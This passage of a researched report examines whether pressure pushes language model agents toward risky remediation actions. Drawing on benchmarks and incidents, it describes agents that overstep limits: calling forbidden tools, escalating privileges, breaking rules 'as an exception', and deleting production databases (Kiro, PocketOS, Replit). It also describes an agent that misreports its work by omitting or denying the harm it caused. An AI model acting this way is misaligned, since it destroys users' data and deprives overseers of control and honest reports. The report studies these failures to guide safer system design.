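The rule selects the action with the smallest combined impact and risk from the permitted actions that pass every required check. The number λ sets how heavily risk counts. The gate g depends on the action, the evidence E and the organisation's policy Π, and equals 1 only if the action has met all the conditions, including any approval. An action that fails the gate is excluded, however good its score. The rule is a proposal, and anyone using it would have to estimate the impact, the risk and λ from their own incidents.

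*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to a payment service cut off by a network fault. Restarting the service matched the fault best, and two simpler methods chose it. But a restart could have corrupted unfinished payments, and its irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. The paper's system rejected the restart and drained connections instead, which scored 0.12 and ended the incident in 52 seconds. Because irreversibility has its own limit, the system rejects any remedy that exceeds it, however well the remedy scores on other measures.

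*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines reversibility with *blast radius*, the share of users, systems or data that an action can harm if it goes wrong:

RC(a) = 1 − [B(a) ÷ B_max] × [1 − r(a)]

RC is confidence in the rollback, B(a) is the action's blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration, and r(a) is the action's reversibility from 0 to 1. The system acts automatically if RC reaches a set threshold and otherwise requests human input. The researchers set r from 30 recoveries they labelled by hand. Configuration rollback got 0.90, rate limiting 0.45, shifting traffic 0.30, draining 0.20 and restarting 0.10.

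Thirty cases are a small sample for five kinds of action, and dividing by B_max makes an action's RC depend on which other actions are on the list. Suppose restarting one server could affect a tenth as many users as the most far-reaching action on the list. Its RC is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.91. If the restart is the only action on the list, B ÷ B_max becomes 1 and its RC falls to 0.10, although the restart is no more dangerous.

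Fixed scores for each kind of action also leave out the circumstances. A system that scored Knight's removal of the new code like a configuration rollback would have given it at least 0.90. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for responding to cyberattacks, lets software act on its own only when the action is reversible, and requires it to write a reversal script for each one. A script is a better safeguard than a label because someone can test it. But the design counts cutting off a user's live session as reversible, even though no script can recover the user's unsaved work.

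### A quick repair or a reversible one

Suppose a damaged entry in a queue of orders has stopped the shop's checkout, costing the shop $10,000 a minute. The engineer can delete the whole queue in 5 minutes, or copy it somewhere safe and then delete it, which takes 25. She believes every order in the queue is also in the main database, but there is a 5 per cent chance that she is wrong. If she is, deleting the only copy would cost $6 million. With a copy, the mistake would cost $400,000 in delays and extra work.

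Making the repair reversible does not make her any less likely to be wrong. It reduces the damage, so D in the earlier inequality, L × t > p × D, becomes the difference between the two losses:

$10,000 × 20 = $200,000, which is less than 0.05 × ($6,000,000 − $400,000) = $280,000

On these figures she should make the copy. The quick deletion would be better only if her chance of being wrong were below about 3.6 per cent.

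Her third option is to spend three minutes looking up a sample of the queued orders in the database. Suppose this would reveal most mistakes and leave only a 1 per cent chance of deleting orders that exist nowhere else.

| Option | Cost of the outage | Expected cost of a mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | $50,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| Copy, then delete | $250,000 | $20,000 | $270,000 |
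| Check a sample, then delete | $80,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |

The third total should be about $10,000 higher, because the check would sometimes find missing orders and she would then have to make the copy. That option is still by far the cheapest on average. A shop that could not survive a $6 million loss should make the copy anyway. It should also prepare a command that sets a damaged queue aside and starts an empty one, so that the next engineer has a quick, reversible repair.

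## Whether urgency makes language model agents take riskier actions

Urgent wording may change a language model's answer, though it would not change the output of a formula that ranks repairs. A *language model agent* is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as calling a tool, reads the result and then chooses the next action, until the task is finished. The agent receives all its information about an incident as text, including a manager's message that the shop is losing $10,000 a minute.

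The agent doesn't tire. A person with ten minutes left may skip a check because there is no time for it, but a model can generate the same next step whether the prompt gives it ten minutes or ten days. HEART's multiplier of 11 for a shortage of time is therefore no guide to how an agent will behave. Urgency can still affect an agent in four ways:

- **Urgent words.** The prompt or a later message stresses that the matter is pressing.
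- **A shrinking budget.** The agent has fewer steps, or less time or money, than a careful procedure needs.
- **Repeated tool failures.** The permitted tools return errors, though another attempt might work.
- **A blocked route.** No permitted action can reach the goal, so the agent has to break a rule or give up.

A real incident can involve all four, and so can an experiment. When an experiment does, it is hard to tell which one changed the agent's behaviour. This matters to a company choosing a remedy, because toning down its alert messages, for example, wouldn't help an agent that has no permitted way to finish the job.

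### A permitted tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios, each run with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", in which an AI system copies itself or gathers resources without permission. All the tools are simulated.

In each scenario, the agent has a job, such as auditing a company's encryption, and can do it with either a permitted tool or a prohibited one. The instructions name the prohibited tool, with a warning not to use it and a description of the harm it would cause.

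In every run, even before the researchers apply any pressure, the permitted tool always returns an error and only the forbidden tool can finish the task. The researchers tell the agent that the fault lies in the system behind the permitted tool, so debugging the request won't help.

The agent receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, from senders ranging from automated systems to senior executives. The six kinds of pressure involve time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of more power, and weaker oversight. The last kind, labelled "evaluation awareness", concerns the chance of getting caught, not noticing a test. On the time pressure scale, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.

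After each message, the agent gets up to 12 turns. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or the messages run out. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent called the forbidden tool. The last column below comes from runs in which the researchers gave that tool a harmless name.

| Model | No pressure | All six kinds of pressure | Time pressure alone | All six, harmless name |
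|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 64.2 |

Each run used only one kind of pressure, so the "all six" columns show averages across the kinds. Time pressure had no special effect, since its average of 46.4 per cent falls between 42.8 for offers of power and 49.0 for financial pressure.

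Changing the tool's name made a large difference to some models. In one scenario, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool's function and the consequences described in its warning stayed the same, but across all the scenarios such renaming raised o4-mini's score from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. This matters in production because engineers usually name a dangerous tool after what it does rather than the harm it could cause.

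The agents understood the rules. When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered in more than 99 per cent of cases that it was not.

### How much of the rise is due to pressure

The two scores that Sehwag and colleagues compare differ in the number of rounds as well as in pressure. The baseline covers one round, while the high-pressure score counts every failure over as many as 13. Even if the pressure messages had no effect, an agent with 13 chances to call the forbidden tool would probably do so more often than an agent with one.

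If the chance in each round stays at the baseline, p₀, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one call in 13 rounds is

1 − (1 − p₀)¹³

For GPT-4o, p₀ is 4.7 per cent and the formula gives 46.5 per cent, almost exactly the measured score of 46.1 per cent. Repetition alone could therefore explain GPT-4o's whole increase. But the formula fits other models poorly. It predicts 25 per cent for o3 and 38 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, far more than their measured scores, probably because a model that refuses once in a scenario tends to keep refusing. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it predicts 39 per cent, only half the measured score, so the messages probably changed that model's behaviour.

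The timing of the failures also casts doubt on deadlines as the main cause, because most failures happened before the pressure became severe. On average, 34.9 per cent of a model's failures came before any pressure message, 23.3 per cent came after the first and mildest, and only 1.4 per cent came after the last and strongest. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a scenario ends early if the agent fails it easily.

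The benchmark also never lets an agent end a task by declaring that it can't finish safely, even though this is the right answer when only the forbidden tool works. The agent just receives the next message. GPT-4o gave up in about half of its rounds and still scored 46.1 per cent. A company's agent should be able to hand such a task to a person.

The main baseline uses only the original task message, although the scenario files include neutral messages. Sending twelve neutral messages would be a fairer baseline, because the agent would have as many chances to use the forbidden tool as it has under pressure. The kinds of pressure also overlap. In a published example, one message told the agent that it had 96 hours to finish and that unauthorised actions had about a 9 per cent chance of being detected. The agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, cited both before it used the forbidden tool.

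### Long tasks, unreliable tools and impossible goals

Agents can also break rules without receiving an urgent message. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) first tested this with TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within a budget and other limits. In one version, they extended the task beyond 50 steps and gave the agent no corrections. In another, the tools sometimes returned errors, partial results or badly formatted text. Agents followed fewer of the rules in both versions, and they were more likely to break the user's explicit requirements than to produce an obviously impractical trip.

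This shows that long tasks and unreliable tools can make an agent less dependable, but not that the agent chose to take a risk. It may have forgotten a rule it read 50 steps earlier. Jiang and Tang attribute the failures of smaller models mainly to forgetting.

The main experiment used adapted versions of TravelPlanner and two other benchmarks, plus a medical scenario. It included rules that conflicted with the goal, such as a ban on flights when only a flight would arrive in time. Some tasks could not be completed within the rules, so the correct response was to refuse and explain why. The high-pressure condition therefore combined urgent wording with rules that obstructed the goal.

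Jiang and Tang measured safety as the average share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied at each step. GPT-4o's safety score fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while its rate of reaching the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, but only two of the five models they tested without a remedy, including GPT-4o, reached the goal more often under high pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety score fell from 0.692 to 0.468, and it also reached the goal less often.

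One example comes closer to isolating the effect of urgency. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. It found from the railway timetables that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, then booked a flight "as an exception", citing the urgency. When the researchers removed the urgent wording, the agent again found no train that would arrive in time, but refused to book a flight. This is the right comparison, but they present it as a case study and do not report how often the agent behaved this way.

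Jiang and Tang also compared three remedies. *Safety prompting* repeats the rules prominently. *Self-reflection* has the agent check its plan for violations before acting. *Pressure isolation* separates the part of the agent that plans from the urgent messages and failing tools. The scores below are for high pressure, and higher scores are safer.

| Model | No remedy | Safety prompting | Self-reflection | Pressure isolation |
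|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.468 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.328 | 0.409 | 0.334 | 0.354 |

The researchers favour isolation, which clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. It barely helped GPT-4o, and safety prompting worked better for Qwen3-32B. With isolation, Qwen's score fell only a little as pressure rose, partly because isolation also lowered its score under low pressure.

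Isolation resembles keeping an incident commander out of the technical work. But an urgent message may contain facts the planner needs, such as an outage cost of $10,000 a minute. Without that figure, the planner can't judge whether a bypass that saves 15 minutes is worth the risk. A better design would pass on the cost and leave out the urgent wording.

### Better reasoning and better excuses

Jiang and Tang also claim that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models write better justifications for breaking a rule. They had GPT-4o score each agent's written reasoning from 0 to 5 for how far the agent acknowledged a rule and then argued for overriding it. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 1.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.4 and GPT-4o 4.6. With self-reflection, GPT-4o's score rose to 4.8 and its safety score fell slightly.

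The evidence that capable models write more elaborate excuses is reasonable, though GPT-4o judged its own reasoning as well as other models'. Jiang and Tang checked its judgments against human ratings on only a small subset, and they acknowledge that it may favour reasoning like its own. The evidence that the excuses *cause* violations is weaker. Llama-3-70B scored 3.5 for its excuses, more than Qwen3-32B, but its safety score fell by only 0.034 under pressure, compared with 0.130 for Qwen. A model might also choose an action first and produce the excuse afterwards.

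Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10 across 12 models) between a model's general ability, as measured by its rating on the LMArena leaderboard, and its tendency to use the forbidden tool. A company can't assume from these results that a more capable model will be either safer or more dangerous under pressure.

If an agent writes that it is making an exception to a policy, a program or a colleague could spot the statement and stop the action before it runs. This check would miss a smaller model that has forgotten the policy, because the model would not write that it is making an exception.

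### Failed tools and broader privileges

The most relevant experiment for a company that uses agents on live systems concerns tool privileges. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, followed by human reviewers, checked that any one of the six tools could complete the task under normal conditions.

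The researchers then made the low-privilege tools return temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. An agent had up to five turns to retry, switch to another low-privilege tool or move to a high-privilege one. The researchers counted it as over-privileged if it used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones. The experiment did not vary deadlines or urgent wording, so its results are evidence about how agents respond to tool failures, not to urgency.

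Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Qwen3-8B was the worst, at 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10 per cent.

GPT-5.2 chose high-privilege tools more often after repeated failures. It chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Testing this agent only with working tools would have missed most of these cases.

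Many models had some of their worst results on infrastructure tasks, such as those involving cloud services and security operations. GPT-5.2 used excessive privileges in 14.3 per cent of these tasks and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 46.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that models doing this kind of work treat powerful operations as a legitimate response to a fault. That seems plausible, since engineers often fix such faults with administrator access.

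Some of this behaviour might be sensible during an outage. The benchmark's designers know that the third low-privilege tool is adequate, but the agent has just seen two others fail. If each attempt takes three minutes and the shop is losing $10,000 a minute, another failed attempt would cost $30,000. An engineer might reasonably ask for break-glass access at that point, but her request would set off an alarm and lead to a review, while the agents in this experiment could pick a more powerful tool from the list.

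General safety training did not reliably help models choose the less powerful of two permitted tools, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. After training with a method called AgentAlign, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's harm score on a test of harmful requests fell from 41.9 to 6.7, but its rate of excessive privilege rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also prompted agents to prefer low privileges and to retry at the same level before escalating. This helped, but less so once tools began to fail. They got better results by training models on examples of cautious tool choice and then rewarding them most for finishing with low-privilege tools. Escalation was acceptable only after a real attempt to avoid it. The training reduced the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B used excessive privileges from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, with little loss of general ability. That is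 still too often for a company to rely on training alone.

### Urgent wording by itself

Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of requests in *CredLeakBench*, and their result suggests the opposite. They tested whether agents would enter passwords and personal details on fake login pages. In one setting, the user asked the agent to sign in at a given address. In the other, the user asked it only to sort through an inbox that contained a fraudulent email.

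The neutral requests stated only the task, while the urgent ones added a reason to hurry, such as an account that would lock in ten minutes or a client call about to start. The table shows the percentage of runs on fake pages in which each agent leaked information.

| Model | Sign-in, neutral | Sign-in, urgent | Inbox, neutral | Inbox, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
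| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.9 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 62.5 | 56.2 | 25.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.2 | 35.9 | 15.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.9 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.6 | 87.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 |

When the user asked the agent to sign in, urgent wording reduced leaks in six of the seven models. Agents completed legitimate logins about as often with the urgent wording as without it, so the drop was not because they had stopped signing in. In the inbox setting, leaks fell in four models, rose in two and stayed the same in one. These figures are less certain because each rests on only 32 fake-page scenarios, run three times. Opus 4.8's leak rate, for example, rose to 6.2 per cent, which is about two scenarios per run.

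Urgency may have helped because it is a familiar sign of fraud. Security training warns people about messages that demand immediate action, and models have probably learned the same association. An agent repairing a checkout would have less reason to be suspicious, since urgent messages are normal during an outage. The result therefore shows that urgent wording doesn't make agents more reckless in every setting, but not that it makes them safer in production.

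In a third setting, the fraudulent email concerned a real bill or account problem, and the agent could find the genuine site in its own records. Six models completed the task safely at least once, and all six did so most often when the wording was urgent. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 54.2 per cent of cases with urgent wording and 25.0 per cent with neutral wording. Urgency seems to have made agents more willing to act, and in this setting a safe action was available.

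Cautious wording had a larger effect than urgent wording on several models. When users asked the agent to check the address first, GPT-5-mini's leaks in the sign-in setting fell from 59.9 to 9.4 per cent, but it also failed to complete 46.9 per cent of legitimate logins. Ahmed and colleagues got better results by giving agents the official web address and telling them to compare it with the one on the page. GPT-5-mini then leaked less and completed more legitimate logins than it did without this guidance. Similarly, giving a repair agent the correct server name and requiring a comparison before any deletion would be more useful than telling it to be careful.

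### What carries over to a real incident

None of these experiments reproduces an outage in which the risky action is correct. In PropensityBench the forbidden tool is always wrong, so an agent that never took any emergency action would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless in a lockout. Ahmed and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including legitimate logins, so an agent that refuses everything scores worse.

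An agent that takes more risks does not necessarily cause greater losses. Suppose urgent wording raises the share of needless bypasses from 5 to 15 per cent of the incidents that don't require one, but lowers the share of missed bypasses from 40 to 10 per cent of the incidents that do. If a needless bypass costs $250,000 on average and a missed one costs $100,000, whether urgent wording raises or lowers total losses depends on how often a bypass is needed.

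| Incidents that need a bypass | Loss with calm wording | Loss with urgent wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | $1.8 million | $3.2 million |
| 80 of 100 | $3.45 million | $1.55 million |

These numbers are invented. If an experiment measured only needless bypasses, the urgent wording would look harmful in both companies. Most companies are probably closer to the first row, because a well-run system has a permitted repair for most faults.

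Models may also detect that they are being tested. In PropensityBench, the permitted tool's name starts with "complete", the forbidden one often has an alarming name, and the instructions repeat warnings in bold. A model that detects the test might behave better than it would in production, or it might treat the harm as fictional and behave worse. Jiang and Tang argue that their results are a "conservative lower bound" on the danger because real stakes would add pressure. But real stakes could also make an agent more cautious, as urgent wording seems to have done on the fake login pages.

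The results also depend on the model. Sehwag and colleagues tested systems such as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their scores don't establish rates for later models. The low rates for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 in the privilege experiment are encouraging, but its tasks differ too much from those in PropensityBench for a comparison to establish progress. Yang and colleagues found large differences between models in the same experiment, so a company has to test the model it plans to use.

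### An experiment that would isolate urgency

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. The agent could work on a copy of the shop's systems in which commands really run and the checkout really fails. It would have a permitted repair command and a break-glass tool with an ordinary name. The researchers would then vary four conditions independently:

| Condition | First version | Second version |
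|---|---|---|
| Wording | States the fault and its cost plainly | States the same facts and tells the agent to hurry |
| Budget | 40 steps | 10 steps, enough for the repair but not for every check |
| Tool failures | None | Two connection errors before the permitted command gives its real answer |
| Permitted route | The command repairs the fault | The command replies that it can't repair this fault |

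This gives 16 combinations. Every run should contain the same number of messages, so that an agent under pressure doesn't get extra chances to fail. A run should end when the agent reports the problem to a person.

The two wordings must state the same loss per minute, because adding "we are losing $10,000 a minute" changes L in the inequality L × t > p × D and should therefore affect the decision. The researchers should vary the loss separately. A good agent would use the bypass more readily when the loss per minute rises, and would ignore the instruction to hurry.

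The bypass should be worth its risk in only half of the scenarios, so that the researchers can count needless and missed bypasses separately.

The experiment would need nearly 700 suitable runs with each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in needless bypasses from 10 to 15 per cent. The same 1,400 or so runs would also test the other three conditions, because each condition divides the runs in half. Testing whether urgent wording does more harm after tool failures would take about four times as many runs for an effect of the same size. The runs would also need to cover more than one scenario, since the agent might respond to some peculiarity of a single scenario.

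What a company should build depends on why its agents use the bypass needlessly. If they do so mainly after connection errors, more reliable tools and a limit on escalation should help. If they do so mainly when the permitted command can't repair the fault, the company needs a better permitted repair or a quick way for the agent to reach a person. Making alerts calmer would be worth much effort only if the wording itself has a large effect.

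## Remediation agents and the permissions they inherit

A *remediation agent* is a language model agent that diagnoses incidents and can propose or carry out repairs on production systems. One example is Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells to customers of its Azure cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.)

Microsoft illustrates the product with a 3:47 am alert that an application called prod-api is running short of memory. The agent acknowledges the alert and finds that memory use has climbed for two hours to 94 per cent. There is no recent release to roll back, but the agent's notes show a restart solved a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart and lists this evidence above two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny". Once somebody approves, the agent restarts the application, checks that memory use has fallen to 42 per cent and reports that the incident is over.

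The same fault has now occurred twice. The agent stopped the harm with a restart but did not find the cause, and the restart may have erased the evidence. An engineer woken at that hour might well have restarted it too.

The main benefit is speed. Microsoft gives the example of a fault that takes an engineer five minutes to investigate and another ten to fix by hand. A remediation agent could remove most of those ten minutes, unless the person who has to approve the restart takes that long to respond.

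### Whether the agent asks, and what it can reach

Azure SRE Agent has separate settings for *run mode*, which determines whether it needs approval before acting, and *permissions*, which determine which systems it can access.

In Review mode, the agent waits for an administrator to approve each change to the customer's Azure systems. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without approval.

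Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar faults alone. However, the same guidance lists Autonomous as the default mode for an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles incidents. A team that accepts the default could therefore let the agent act on production incidents without the recommended review.

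Azure creates a separate account for the agent, which determines the agent's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels. "Reader" lets the agent examine systems, and "Privileged" also lets it change them. Even a Reader agent normally receives a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, which can contain many groups of systems. Companies that think of the agent as read-only may not expect this. If the agent wrongly closed an alert, it could hide an incident from the people on call.

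In every run mode, the agent won't run delete commands or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys, and it can't modify a system that an administrator has locked as read-only. These limits would stop it from deleting a database in the most obvious way, but they wouldn't stop every harmful change, because a bad configuration can also take a service down. One of Microsoft's examples of a command the agent can run, if its permissions allow, gives privileges to other accounts.

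An agent whose own identity lacks a permission can ask to use an administrator's. For example, a Reader agent that needs to restart prod-api asks an administrator to authorise the operation, carries it out with that person's permissions and then returns to its own identity. It has to ask even in Autonomous mode, so a Reader agent can't repair anything when no administrator is available.

This is routine elevation of privileges, not break-glass access, and it gives little protection if the administrator approves requests without reading them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that the users are careless, since most of the requests may be harmless. But somebody who has approved 13 requests in a row probably pays less attention to the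 next one.

Amazon's Kiro gets its permissions differently. It is a coding tool, not a specialised remediation agent, but it can also change live systems. AWS told The Stack that users choose which actions Kiro can take and that, by default, it requests approval before taking any. In the incident described below, it used the role of the engineer who was running it.

| Source of the agent's powers | Example | What the agent can reach |
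|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | Azure SRE Agent in normal use | Whatever the company has assigned to the agent |
| The engineer who started it | Kiro in the December 2025 incident | Whatever the engineer's role allows |
| A grant requested during the task | Azure SRE Agent borrowing an administrator's permissions | Whatever the administrator can do, for one operation |

Giving an agent its own identity makes it easier to limit and review. The company can remove the agent's access without affecting any engineer, and the log shows which changes the agent made. If an agent uses an engineer's role, a reviewer may see only the engineer's name unless the log also records the tool.

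### The argument from inheritance

These arrangements raise a particular worry about agents in emergencies, which rests on four premises:

1. An agent acts with the permissions of the person responding to the incident.
2. Responders hold their widest permissions during incidents.
3. Urgent messages and failing tools may lead an agent to choose riskier actions.
4. An agent acts faster than people can intervene.

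If all four are true, an agent that misdiagnoses the problem could do the most damage when people are least able to stop it. In the earlier inequality, L × t > p × D, wide permissions increase D, the possible damage, and pressure increases p, the probability of error.

Vendors' own descriptions are good evidence that some agents act with a person's permissions. Whether an agent does so depends on how the company sets it up. An agent with its own narrow identity inherits nothing from the responder unless someone approves a request.

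Responders' permissions are widest during incidents because break-glass access exists to expand them. The claim that an agent will then hold those emergency permissions is an inference. There seems to be no public case of this, and an engineer could prevent it by opening the break-glass session in a separate window that the agent can't use.

The effect of urgency is uncertain, because the experiments on pressure point in different directions and none of them reproduces a real outage.

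Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), an update from a software hosting company, argues that a person hesitates before a bad command while an agent just calls the next tool. The deletion itself takes equally long either way, so the agent is faster only because it spends less time beforehand, when a person might have doubts or a colleague might object. But human hesitation is less reliable than Railway suggests. GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion of his company's database only after most of the data was gone.

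### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that shows them their spending. The interruption lasted about 13 hours, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026).

The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon instead blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

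The two accounts are compatible, because the environment was deleted only through the combination of the broad role and the repair Kiro attempted. Amazon is right that an engineer using the same role could have made the same mistake by hand, but that doesn't show an engineer would have been as likely to make it.

Amazon did not explain in its public rebuttal what Kiro did. Since Kiro asks for permission by default, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had set Kiro not to ask. The first would be a failure of human review, and the second would mean nobody reviewed the action. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. That is a sensible response to either failure, although The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer.

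Amazon also said the outage affected no other service and led to no customer inquiries. The case therefore matters much more for how the deletion happened than for the harm it did.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post that is the main source for Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

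During a routine task, the agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands.

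One request deleted the production database and its backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, though it eventually recovered it.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had broken its rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy used for testing. A model generates such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of how the agent chose the action, although many people read it as a confession. The token's permissions and the location of the backups are much better established.

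Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. *Postgress volume lost* (2026) is a support thread about data that another API request had apparently erased in April. In it, a Railway employee confirmed that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay. According to a summary on daily.dev, it also delayed the deletion of backups and built a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones stored on disk.

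With the delay, PocketOS would probably have had a shorter outage instead of losing its data. The database would still have become unavailable at once, but Crane could have restored it as soon as he noticed. The delay protects rarely used data less, since people may not notice that an archive is missing within two days.

Neither case is a documented use of break-glass access. By Amazon's account, Kiro used an ordinary role that was too broad. Cursor's agent used a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose, so this was an unsanctioned workaround, like the use of the engineer's old key in the first section. The published accounts also don't show that either agent was responding to a declared incident. The cases are good evidence that agents can misuse excessive permissions during ordinary work, but not of how an agent would use emergency permissions during an outage.

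### Rebuilding reported accidents

News reports usually describe what an agent did but don't show whether the supposed cause produced the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* with ROGUE-AI, a system that uses language model agents to rebuild reported incidents on computers with no connection to real services.

Rebuilt incidents normally have two versions, one with the hazard blamed in the incident report and a control without it. For example, in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. In ROGUE-AI's version, a user reports a broken search function, and the software's tests use the production database. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair deletes 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. A program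 then checks whether the records are gone, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

The researchers measure the effect of the hazard on a model as

τ = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, a difference (τ) of about 18 percentage points. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and at most 1 per cent without it.

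Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89 per cent of 108 replications. This figure is less useful for judging current models because the five models in the main runs reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108, or 53 per cent. The researchers reproduced another 23 only with older or weaker models, and 16 more after further changes, such as giving agents more turns or adding product details that the original report had left out.

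The Kiro incident was among the 12 that the researchers never reproduced. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the environment in any of 30 repeated sessions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. Reports of the incident describe the deletion but not the conversation and tool outputs that led to it, so the researchers had to guess those. Their result therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times.

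Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents of real-world harm involving agents, of which 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require (21). Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, was a minor cause, although it gets much of the attention in agent security. The catalogue includes only incidents that became public, which probably favours dramatic ones.

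Wang and colleagues then tested ways to prevent the harm, using replications in which a model had already failed repeatedly. Without intervention, the models caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of these sessions. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's message left the rate at 67 to 80 per cent. A note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would wipe the production database, worked much better. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, though some other models did so in up to 62 per cent.

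Removing pressure from the task reduced harm most for the two OpenAI models, to 16 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. This somewhat supports the premise about urgency, but only in tasks the researchers selected because the models tended to fail them.

Somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning. Crane could not have warned an agent about powers he did not know his token had. A company that does know about a hazard can often remove it, for example by giving the tests their own database.

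The experiments also show why a review should not rely on an agent's account of its work. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them it omitted or denied the harm in its final message. A reviewer should read the log of commands and check the system itself, as ROGUE-AI does.

### Vague instructions and wrong targets

An alert often identifies the service in trouble but not the thing to repair. Ji and colleagues tested what coding agents do with incomplete instructions. They wrote 69 routine operational tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, and worded each one 32 ways without changing the system or the correct action. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do.

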